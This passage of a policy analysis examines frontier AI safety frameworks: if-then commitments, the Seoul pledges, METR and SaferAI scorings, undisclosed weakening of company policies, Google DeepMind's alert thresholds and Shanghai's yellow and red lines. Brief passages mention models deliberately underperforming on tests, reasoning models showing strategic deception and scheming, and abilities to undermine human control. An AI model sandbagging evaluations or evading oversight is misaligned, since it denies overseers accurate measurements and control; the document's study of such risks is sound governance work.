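The tests in the middle column are what Karnofsky calls limit evals, the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. An early precedent is the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory asked new physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information, to see how easily such weapons might spread. A model that passes a limit eval may still lack the dangerous ability, because a controlled test is simpler than the real world. But no practical test remains that could settle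 whether it has the ability, so Karnofsky argues that the developer should assume a strong possibility of danger and act accordingly. This rule assigns the burden of proof, which the September example did not do.

The "then" half gets weaker further down the list. For the first ability, the response is still to prevent elicitation and theft, and state-level weapons call for stronger versions of the same protections. For persuasion, Karnofsky suggests an intensive review, which might conclude that the developer should let everyone use the ability so that rule-breakers don't gain an advantage. For automated AI research, he wants preparation for a wide range of risks, including regulatory oversight and international coordination, which no company can put in place alone. The last two abilities are good reasons for alarm, but a developer could not yet write a complete if-then commitment around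 them.

Karnofsky left enforcement, transparency and accountability out of this paper too. He disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He asks drafters to weigh the cost of delaying AI products against the damage prevented, and his household has a stake in the result, though this does not refute his arguments.

### The objections Karnofsky raised himself

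Several of the strongest objections come from the Carnegie Endowment primer itself. Karnofsky described work on these commitments as experimenting and prototyping, and warned that if dangerous abilities appeared within a few years, the commitments might not be good enough to contain them. He also conceded that the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought of. He replied that different dangers often call for the same protections. A developer that has secured its weights against terrorists, for example, has also made them harder to steal for purposes no drafter foresaw. That seems right for security, but a filter trained to recognise questions about weapons will do little against an unforeseen danger.

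Karnofsky grants skeptics that it is difficult to weigh the costs and benefits of a new technology in advance, but sees no good alternative if protections take a long time to build. Soon afterwards, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) went further and argued that companies should treat risk management like their products, releasing it early and improving it repeatedly. This gets protections into use sooner, but a promise is also easier to abandon when the company expects to revise it.

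The objection that has mattered most since then is that careful developers would bind themselves while careless ones raced ahead. Karnofsky replied that nearly every way of reducing AI risk has this problem, and that poor security would also help careless actors, since they could steal a careful developer's model and run it without precautions. For the short term he suggested a competitor exception. He hoped nobody would need it soon because the few companies likely to build the next generation of leading models had all shown interest in such commitments, but that interest turned out to be a weak guarantee that they wouldn't.

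### The predicted path and the actual one

Karnofsky sketched a timeline in September 2024. Over the next one to two years, more companies would publish commitments, perhaps joined by governments and civil society groups, and the early adopters would learn what worked. Formal industry standards and outside audits would start to gain influence towards the end of that period. After about two years at the earliest, policymakers could write regulations based on commitments that had proven practical.

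The first step went much as he expected. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Anthropic also revised its policy after more than two years of use, citing what it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings.

The later steps happened out of order, with regulation somewhat ahead of Karnofsky's schedule and outside auditing behind it. By March 2026, according to Williams and Freund, company frameworks had served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. But in early 2026 Anthropic was still arguing that broad external review of its risk assessments was not feasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it. Karnofsky had written that the long-run success of if-then commitments would probably depend on both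 regulation and qualified auditors.

The fallback did not become a proven practice either. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, in a revision that Karnofsky led the development of. Williams and Freund think the company was right to be honest about a promise it was unlikely to keep, but they worry that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If that happens, lawmakers who build on existing company practice will have fewer examples of developers agreeing to pause.

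## The Seoul commitments and the twelve company frameworks that followed

Most of the company frameworks that lawmakers have drawn on came after 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced the agreement on 21 May 2024, during an AI summit in Seoul. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI governance documents, reproduces the commitments' eight numbered paragraphs, which touch on all five parts of an if-then commitment but leave nearly every decision to the company.

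### The Seoul text, part by part

For the trigger condition, each company sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It may define them by a model's abilities, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by how people will use the model. A model that can coach a novice in making a weapon meets an ability threshold no matter how good the company's filter is, and the filter is part of the required response. If the threshold instead measures the risk that remains after safeguards, a company that trusts its filter can conclude that the model never reached it, and the rest of the commitment never takes effect.

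The company also has to explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. Under the commitments, it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold. The British guidance of 2023 was stricter because it called for observers to agree on whether a breach had occurred.

The determination procedure lacks detail. The company assesses a model before deployment, but before and during training only "as appropriate". It monitors how close a model is to a threshold, but without a set alert level. It considers results from outside evaluators and governments, also "as appropriate". The company judges whether the remaining risk is below its own threshold, and the commitments do not specify who in the company decides or who carries the burden of proof. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the same weakness in voluntary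 commitments in general: the laboratories define the risks, select the criteria and do not have to justify their safety decisions to any forum.

As the required response, companies promise to describe how they will identify and apply safeguards, including changes to a system's behaviour and robust security for unreleased model weights. The text does not specify how strong the safeguards must be or when they must be in place.

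The fallback is the strongest part, and it has two sentences of different strength. Under the first, a company continues to develop and deploy a model only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below its thresholds. Under the second, companies commit "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot apply safeguards that keep the risk below the thresholds. The UK government featured the second sentence in its press release, but the first probably covers more cases. If a company expects to have a working filter in six months, the second sentence does not stop it from selling the model in the meantime, because it has not concluded that safeguards are impossible. The first sentence might, depending on how the company judges the risk during those months. Neither sentence mentions withdrawing a model already on the market.

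The Seoul text has no competitor exception, although the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all came to include a version of one. Under a literal reading, a signatory that uses such an exception to proceed with a model whose risk exceeds its own threshold breaks the promise it made in Seoul. The signatory can argue that it kept the promise because its thresholds measure only the risk it adds to what rivals have already created, and the text defines thresholds loosely enough to allow that argument.

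A company must report how it implements its commitments, but not individual events, so it doesn't have to tell anyone that a model has met a threshold. It must make this information public unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit, and it should share more detail with trusted parties such as its home government. If its approach changes, it must publish an update with its reasons. It must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its risks, so a company could comply by stating that none do.

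### Who published a framework

Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the number of signatories to 20. Twelve of them have published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that have not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are partial cases. IBM has summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung has published a framework for on-device AI.

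*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how these documents change, still found twelve publishing developers in September 2026, 19 months after the deadline. The Seoul text sets no penalty for missing the deadline. All three signatories from mainland China are among the six, and two other important Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed. A company that wants to invoke a competitor exception can therefore always point to rivals that have promised nothing in detail.

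### What the frameworks have in common

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks the twelve frameworks, as they stood in December 2025, for nine elements. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a way of updating the document. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine define capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, nine specify when evaluations take place, and eight set conditions for halting development. Seven commit the company to eliciting a model's full abilities during tests. Six frameworks contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi.

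METR records only whether a framework contains an element, and some entries are generous. Nvidia qualifies as having conditions for halting development because its framework mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", a phrase that doesn't specify when a pause is necessary. The Korean company Naver qualifies as having conditions for halting deployment because it remarks that "in theory" there may be cases in which it should not deploy a system. G42's clause is far better. It requires the company to restrict deployment if it cannot reach the deployment safeguards that a threshold calls for, and to pause further development of the model's abilities if it cannot reach the required security. This matches METR's advice from 2023.

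The frameworks also differ on triggers that look alike. Most of them cover biological weapons and focus on roughly the same kind of attacker, someone without expert training. The table uses the clauses METR quoted to show what would have met the condition in seven of the frameworks.

| Developer | Whom the model would help | What meets the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help in making and using a weapon |
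| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background | Meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI |
| Microsoft | People of medium skill, for a known threat | "Meaningful uplift" |
| Meta (highest tier) | Small groups of low or moderate skill | The model would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario |
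| Magic | A malicious non-expert | Enough guidance to make a viable pandemic agent |
| xAI | Not specified | The model answers at least 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions |

A single model could meet some of these conditions and not others, even if everyone agreed on the test results, largely because the frameworks use different baselines. OpenAI's baseline is fixed at 2021, so a model that gives novices real help still counts after ten rivals have released similar ones. Each of those releases makes Meta's condition harder to meet, because Meta's model is then no longer unique. Meta could therefore have a very dangerous model that doesn't meet its condition.

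The xAI entry is a different kind of rule because it tests the safeguard, measuring how often the model answers questions it should refuse. The limit is 1 in 20 both for a weak model that knows nothing useful about weapons and for a strong model that knows a great deal, although one leaked answer from the strong model could do much more harm. The limit is precise, and anyone with the question set can check it, but it doesn't get stricter as the danger grows.

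### Matching the danger to the safeguard

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter design that links the two measurements. The paper combines practices from aviation, nuclear power and banking with those of AI companies. The developer first states a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then chooses key risk indicators, which are measurable stand-ins for how dangerous the model is, and key control indicators, which are measurable stand-ins for how well the safeguards work. When a risk indicator reaches a given level, the control indicator must reach a level chosen to keep the remaining risk within the tolerance. If the developer cannot reach that control level, it pauses development or deployment until it can.

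An example with invented numbers shows how the levels depend on each other. Suppose a developer will accept an average of one catastrophic attack per thousand years as a result of its model, or 0.001 a year. Its researchers estimate that 50 people a year would seriously try to use the model to make a weapon. The risk indicator is the share of novices who complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks because of the model's help. Making a real weapon is harder than the tasks, so the researchers assume that an attacker with the model's full help succeeds a fifth as often as the novices do.

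| Risk indicator: novices who complete the tasks | Expected attacks a year without safeguards | Control indicator: attackers who may get past the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 × 0.2% = 0.1 | At most 1 in 100 |
| 10% | 50 × 2% = 1 | At most 1 in 1,000 |

When the risk indicator rises from 1% to 10%, the safeguards must become ten times as reliable. A critic can also see which assumption to dispute. If 500 people a year would try, rather than 50, both control levels become ten times stricter even though the model is the same. The developer therefore has to monitor the outside world as well as its models, which Campos and colleagues also ask for.

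The example also shows why companies might avoid such numbers. If red-teamers make 300 independent attempts to get past a safeguard and all of them fail, they can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 failed attempts. The estimate of 50 attackers is even less certain, and a company that published it would invite an argument that current evidence can't settle. But a company that publishes a threshold without such an estimate is still making the same assumptions without stating them. The imaginary Alder's commitment also has two levels, but nothing in it shows that the safeguard level is strict enough.

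### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, turned this yardstick into 65 weighted criteria and applied them to the twelve frameworks as they stood in 2025. Three members of the team had helped write the yardstick. The criteria fall under four headings of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. The team scored each company on each criterion from 0 to 100%, giving quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, and two other researchers reviewed the scoring. Firm wording ("we will") scored higher than permissive wording ("we may").

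Total scores ran from 34% down to 8%, with a median of 18%. The table sets them beside three of METR's elements.

| Developer | Total score (Stelling and colleagues) | Capability thresholds (METR) | Conditions for halting deployment (METR) | Conditions for halting development (METR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
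| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | 16% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | 16% | No | No | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No | No | No |

The six frameworks that contain all of METR's elements also ranked in the top six, so two quite different methods produce roughly the same order. The totals are low partly because the criteria come from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting what their rivals had already written.

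A high score does not show that a company is safe. The team scored only the documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The team cites xAI, which released Grok 4 without the accompanying model card despite having committed to share evaluation results. A company also earns points for having a threshold, even one set too high to detect any danger. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

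The results for triggers and safeguards are worse than the totals suggest. Eight of the twelve frameworks scored 10% or less for numerical danger thresholds, mostly because they rely on phrases like "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". No framework scored above 10% for measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, and none sets a target such as "fewer than 1% of attempts to get around the safeguards succeed". Security targets scored better. G42 scored 90% for describing which attackers each level of security must keep out, and Google DeepMind scored well by adopting RAND's security levels. Security teams could borrow established standards, which did not exist for misuse.

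The criterion closest to Campos's central idea is whether a framework shows that its pairs of thresholds keep the remaining risk within the company's stated tolerance. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, because it gives reasons for matching particular security levels to particular abilities. OpenAI and Meta scored 25%, and half of the companies scored 10% or less. The companies could hardly have scored higher, because none had defined its tolerance as a probability and a severity. xAI came close to defining the severity, with a limit of more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars in damage, but it did not give a probability.

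No framework scored more than 50% on halting development when safeguards fall short. Those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored 50%, each with a gap. OpenAI promised to halt development at its highest threshold, but the promise did not cover models already on sale. Anthropic's commitment was firmer about training than about deployment. Meta's applied only to a model that uniquely enabled an attack. xAI said that it "may" temporarily shut down a system.

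The other eight scored 25% or less, including G42, whose clause contains no "may". METR did not list xAI among the companies with conditions for halting development. Careful readers evidently disagree about which of these sentences would require a company to stop, and a company's own lawyers would have at least as much room to interpret them.

The frameworks scored best on defining who decides whether to go ahead, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. But the decision-maker is usually a senior executive, and few companies give anyone independent the power to object. Seven scored zero for internal audit, and all twelve scored zero for promising that outside evaluators could report their findings without interference. Among the safeguards, measures against a loss of human control over AI scored lowest, with a median of 6%. The frameworks mostly describe research the companies intend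 to do, so the "then" half of the commitment does not yet exist for this danger.

### Changes that companies did not announce

These scores describe the frameworks at one moment. Half of the twelve changed in 2026, and some of the best clauses are gone. Anthropic and Naver had the highest scores for specifying how often they would test their models, and both have since replaced those rules. Meta's framework used to list "Do not release" as the measure for a high-risk model, but its second version lists "Deploy with mitigations".

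Stelling and colleagues had noticed two companies weakening their frameworks without clear justification. Zhu set out to measure this for every company that had published more than one version, tracing 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

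Companies usually did not fully disclose their changes. They gave some account for eight of the twelve pairs, which together contain 392 material changes. On the strict standard, the accounts did not fully disclose 252 of these, or 64%. On the lenient standard, which counts a change as disclosed if the account at least names the kind of commitment affected, 118 changes (30%) went unmentioned. For the other 134, about a third of all the changes, the company named the kind of commitment affected but did not fully explain what had changed. Google DeepMind, for example, announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous abilities, and in the same revision dropped the figure "2x" from its threshold for accelerated AI research.

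The 64% excludes the revisions with the most and least disclosure. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, which contain 88 material changes, so Zhu could not calculate a rate for them. Anthropic published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its revisions, and Zhu counts those as fully disclosed.

More worryingly, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. On the strict standard, companies failed to disclose 70% of the weakenings but only 52% of the strengthenings. On the lenient standard, the rates were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies therefore seem about equally likely to mention the area of a change in either direction, but more likely to explain a strengthening properly.

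The 75% excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of them from Meta's second version, so it is not the share of all changes that were loosening. If the new commitments count as strengthening, weakened commitments make up a little under half of all material changes. A simple count also treats every commitment as equal, though some matter more than others. A company that drops a promise to pause and adds three promises to hold meetings has weakened its framework, although the count would show a net strengthening.

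Zhu also gives separate rates for the commitments that matter most to an if-then structure.

| Kind of commitment | Material changes | Of these, with a company account | Not fully disclosed (strict) | Not mentioned at all (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers and thresholds | 69 | 60 | 60% | 18% |
| Consequences of a result | 60 | 57 | 53% | 28% |
| Governance | 86 | 67 | 78% | 36% |
| All nine kinds | 480 | 392 | 64% | 30% |

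Companies rarely omit changes to their triggers, but often describe them too vaguely for a reader to see what changed. They properly disclose nearly half of their changes to consequences and omit more than a quarter. For example, Anthropic's first revision replaced a commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", but its changelog did not identify the change. Each category contains few changes, however. The plausible range is 47% to 71% for triggers and 40% to 65% for consequences, and Zhu draws no conclusion from the differences between categories.

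The main reason for caution is that language models did most of the coding. A Claude model made the first pass under rules Zhu wrote, and Claude models also ran the reliability checks, so the tools came from one of the companies under study. Zhu decided the disputed cases, and no other person coded independently. The models agreed well on whether a change was material and on its direction, but less well on whether the company had disclosed it. On disclosure, agreement for the two additional models fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of those disputes were over whether disclosure was full or partial, which makes the 64% figure less certain than the 30%. On a sample of fifty commitments, the two models put the undisclosed share at 52% and 55%, against Zhu's 58%, so a different coder would probably shift the result by a few points without reversing it.

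The rates also depend on the size of the unit. When measured by whether the account mentions any change in a given section of the framework, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient one to 20%. Zhu also stresses that an omission is not evidence of concealment. People who write a changelog tend to describe the changes they had in mind and leave out smaller edits made along the way.

The Seoul text asked companies to publish updates with their reasons, and the newer legal duties in California and the European Union also focus on how and why a framework changed. Zhu's results suggest that reasons are the wrong thing to ask for, or at least not enough. Anthropic explained its largest revision in more than 14,000 words, and its readers still could not have identified 58 of the 86 material changes from that explanation. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change with its direction.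 A marked-up copy provides most of this information. In the one revision with a marked-up copy that Zhu traced in full, the markings showed all five material changes, while the company's prose accounts fully disclosed only three. But a marked-up copy gives a corrected comma the same prominence as a raised threshold, so someone still has to read it closely.

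## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and the safety margin below a trigger

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both removed a number from the part of their frameworks that governs how early a warning comes. A developer that acted only when a model reached the capability threshold would usually act late. Tests are periodic, so a model may have passed the threshold before anyone checks. Models also keep improving after training, and safeguards can take months to build. The safety margin between the alert threshold and the capability threshold has to account for all three.

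### How much of a sixfold margin is left

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* (2023) committed the company to testing its models at every fourfold rise in effective compute and leaving a sixfold rise between the warning sign and the dangerous level. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, so a developer that doubles both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms raises effective compute fourfold.

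Suppose the alert threshold is at 1 unit of effective compute and the dangerous level is at 6. In the worst case, the developer tests a model just below 1 and finds nothing alarming. The next test is due after a fourfold rise, when the model is just below 4. That test triggers the alert, but only a 1.5-fold rise (6 divided by 4) separates the model from the dangerous level. In general, the guaranteed margin is the full margin divided by the testing interval.

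That margin can be converted into time by assuming a rate of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses the example of a ninefold rise in effective compute per year, with an 81-fold rise per year as double that rate. The table applies both rates to a sixfold margin.

| Test at every | Margin certain to remain | Time left at 9-fold a year | Time left at 81-fold a year |
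|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold rise | 3-fold | 6 months | 3 months |
| 4-fold rise | 1.5-fold | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |
| 6-fold rise | None | None | None |

A margin fixed in compute therefore covers less calendar time when research speeds up. Even two months is a short time to build new safeguards and test them with attacks, let alone one month.

Gains after training can use up what remains of the safety margin. If better tools and prompts improve the model as much as a 1.5-fold rise in effective compute, the model is at the dangerous level by the time the alert goes off. If the gains equal a twofold rise, the model is at 8 on a scale where the danger begins at 6. Poor elicitation has the same effect, because testers then place the model too low on the scale. Anthropic tried to limit this by also testing every three months, whether or not compute had grown. That catches gains sooner, but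 a developer can still add a new tool the week after a test.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept a fourfold rise in effective compute as one reason to fully reassess a model, and had staff forecast informally how much a model might improve before the next assessment. Anthropic attributed the revision to a year's lessons and to its view that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". These general reasons do not explain why it dropped the sixfold figure.

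The most likely explanation is that nobody could verify the figure. To set an alert sixfold below a dangerous level, testers need to know where that level is, and they have no model that has reached it to test. Anthropic acknowledged this difficulty in 2023, when it described writing rules for systems that had never existed as "building the airplane while flying it". Effective compute also measures general performance, and a model's ability to help someone build a weapon need not rise smoothly with it, so a sixfold margin might have been generous for one danger and useless for another.

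Removing the figure was defensible, but nobody can check an informal forecast against the testing interval. An outsider could do that with a sixfold margin and see that it guaranteed only 1.5.

### From a menu of safeguards to recommended levels

Google DeepMind's framework, published in May 2024, uses critical capability levels as its trigger conditions. To set these levels, researchers trace the ways a model could cause severe harm and then identify the minimum ability it would need to play a part (Google DeepMind, 2024). The company runs early-warning evaluations, which test for dangerous abilities, often enough to get notice before a model reaches one of these levels.

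Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* set a target of testing at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. Google DeepMind promised an adequate safety buffer but did not specify its size. With tests that far apart, a sixfold margin like Anthropic's could have been used up before the next test, so Google DeepMind needed a larger one.

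The 2024 version listed possible safeguards, from weaker to stronger, without specifying which ones each critical level called for. It was clearer about the fallback. If a model reached an evaluation threshold before suitable safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as designing more precise tests.

The second version, in February 2025, recommended a security level for each critical level (Google DeepMind, 2025). It also defined the alert threshold as a specific result on the early-warning evaluations and replaced the sixfold testing interval with a promise to test the most powerful models "regularly". A third version followed in September 2025.

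*Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) is the latest version of Google's framework. Its security levels follow RAND's scale of 1 to 5. "Level 2+" is RAND's second level with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers that are not states.

| Critical capability level | What meets it | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) help | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
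| Cyber help | Gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Acceleration of AI research | Has been used to speed AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 |
| Automation of AI research | Can fully do the work of any Google team improving AI, at comparable cost | 4 |

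Google gives a reason for each security level it recommends, taking the expense of protection into account. State hackers might want to steal a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, but Google expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage from a theft, so it considers more expensive protection unwarranted. For automated research, it recommends level 4 but insists that the whole industry would have to adopt it.

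The mapping is fairly complete for security, but the levels are recommendations. Google may apply a lower level if it judges its security adequate, for instance because it matches the security others apply to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. Google has no such mapping for misuse safeguards, so no critical level comes with a required filter or a maximum success rate for attackers. Instead, Google specifies a process in which staff build safeguards, attack them and estimate the remaining risk, and an internal body decides whether that risk is acceptable.

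### What an alert obliges Google to do

Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels for significant but less than severe harm, one for CBRN weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the latter when Google "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. This wording puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas the wording of the critical levels does not clearly do so.

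| Finding | What Google does | What it may then do with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold for a critical level | Estimates how close the model is, analyses the risk and draws up a response plan | Develop and release it, if it has reached no tracked or critical level |
| Tracked level | Assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, and checks that security is adequate | Release it once an internal body accepts the remaining risk |
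| Critical level | Does the same, writes a safety case (a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable) and applies the recommended security or judges other security adequate | Release it once an internal body accepts the remaining risk and the safety case |

The first row is weaker than the word "alert" suggests. Most response plans will centre on safeguards, but Google also allows a plan that moves the alert threshold, if the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Moving the threshold can be reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also means that a warning may result in nothing more than a later warning. Google counts a model between the alert threshold and the critical level as an acceptable risk, whereas the imaginary Alder's commitment treated a near miss as meeting the trigger unless Alder could show otherwise.

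The timing of Google's assessments is also loose. Google requires a full assessment before a new model's first external release. It requires another for later versions only if the model's abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier judgement, and it may give a small group of trusted testers access without an assessment. At other times it tests "as appropriate". A thief can steal weights long before release, so the required test may come too late for the security half of the response. Google's testers do try to include the tools and extra computing power that people will probably use with the model, which accounts for some later gains.

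The threshold for accelerated research is met only after a model "has been used" to speed up progress, so an alert that comes before it has to rely on a forecast. Google may use data on its own researchers' pace, on the grounds that no outsider is likely to put more effort into automating AI research than Google does.

Version 3.1 contains no alert values, so outsiders cannot calculate the margin as they could with Anthropic's first policy. It does not name the "appropriate governance function" that accepts the risk. It also no longer explicitly promises to put development or deployment on hold, and a reader has to infer that promise from the conditions for continuing. Google may judge that its release adds little risk if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public. An alert creates no duty to tell anyone. The reporting duty begins only at a critical level that poses an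 "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, and then Google "aims" to inform the authorities.

### The alerts so far

Google has nevertheless published alerts in its model cards, which accompany model releases. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks without reaching the critical level. Google thought a revised model might reach that level within months, so it tested more often and sped up work on safeguards, as an alert is meant to prompt. But outsiders learned of the alert late because Google published its first safety report on the model weeks after the release, as Kahn and Nolan noted at the time in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*.

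The second alert concerned CBRN weapons. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025) reported that the model had enough knowledge of some stages of making such weapons to reach the alert threshold. Google released the model with safeguards planned for the critical level and continued to evaluate it. The alert led Google to carry out part of the required response early, which the framework did not strictly demand.

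Deep Think was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that used much more computing power to reason about each question. The ordinary 2.5 Pro had not triggered the CBRN alert, so the extra reasoning, rather than a new large training run, seems to have triggered it for Deep Think. Developers can make such gains quickly, and a testing schedule based only on training compute would miss them.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) appeared in November, the same month Google released the model, so reporting had become faster. According to *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, Gemini 3.1 Pro was again above the cyber alert threshold in early 2026 and was more capable at cyber tasks than its predecessor. Google again judged the model to be below the critical level.

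By then, the cyber alert had been on for about nine months. At the illustrative pace of ninefold a year, effective compute would grow about fivefold in that time. Yet Google describes its alert thresholds as only "marginally" earlier than the critical levels. Either the first alert came well before the critical level, or cyber ability grew more slowly than general performance, or Google became more lenient in judging where the critical level lies as models approached it. It is unclear from the published results which of these happened. Staff also get used to an alert that stays on through several releases and take it somewhat less seriously.

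### Gemini 4 Argon

Google launched Gemini 4 Argon at the start of October 2026, initially to selected cyber defenders. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reports that these users got the model without its usual guardrails through the Fairwind Program. Google said the model had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. The staged release fits the framework, which considers the size of a deployment when assessing the remaining risk. By staging the release, Google also acknowledged that cyber ability was by then strong enough to justify limiting access.

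Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against both critical and tracked levels. Separate sections cover independent testing, how well the safeguards against cyber and CBRN misuse withstand attack, and whether the model recognised tests and deliberately underperformed on the CBRN ones. Deliberate underperformance would make the margin below an alert threshold look larger than it is.

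The report found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved. Based on that finding, Google had not yet reached its acceleration level.

### Yellow lines and red lines

The clearest Chinese counterpart is a risk management framework published in July 2025 by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy. It uses a yellow line as an early-warning indicator and a red line as the threshold for intolerable risk. The two lines divide models into three zones, each with its own response.

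| Zone | Response |
|---|---|
| Green, below the yellow line | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring |
| Yellow, between the lines | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |
| Red, above the red line | Suspend development, deployment or both |

The Shanghai laboratory's yellow line is closer in function to Google's tracked level than to Google's alert threshold. Crossing the yellow line requires safeguards and restricted release at once, whereas reaching the alert threshold requires a plan. The red line also differs from Google's critical level. Google may keep developing and selling a model above a critical level if it judges the safeguards good enough, but the Shanghai laboratory stops work at a red line. Its framework therefore has a clearer fallback than Google's and leaves the developer less room to argue for continuing.

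Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory then tested recent leading models against its own red and yellow lines in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The paper covers seven areas of risk and judges each by the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the abilities that would enable harm. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models were in it for self-replication or for strategic deception and scheming. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone, and it called for more detailed work before drawing a firmer conclusion.

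The cyber result seems inconsistent with Google's alert from the same spring, but the difference probably reflects different tests and thresholds more than any disagreement about what the models can do. The two systems also differ in whom they bind. The laboratory was mostly testing other developers' models. Those developers had never accepted its thresholds, so they had no duty to apply the yellow-zone response, and most of them kept selling the models to the public.

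## Claude Opus 4 in May 2025: safeguards applied before the threshold was confirmed

Anthropic's policy in the spring of 2025 went further than Google's alerts, which oblige Google to write a plan. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a dangerous level, it had to treat the model as having reached that level. It released Claude Opus 4 under this rule on 22 May 2025 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had not found that the model needed them.

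### The procedure in version 2.2

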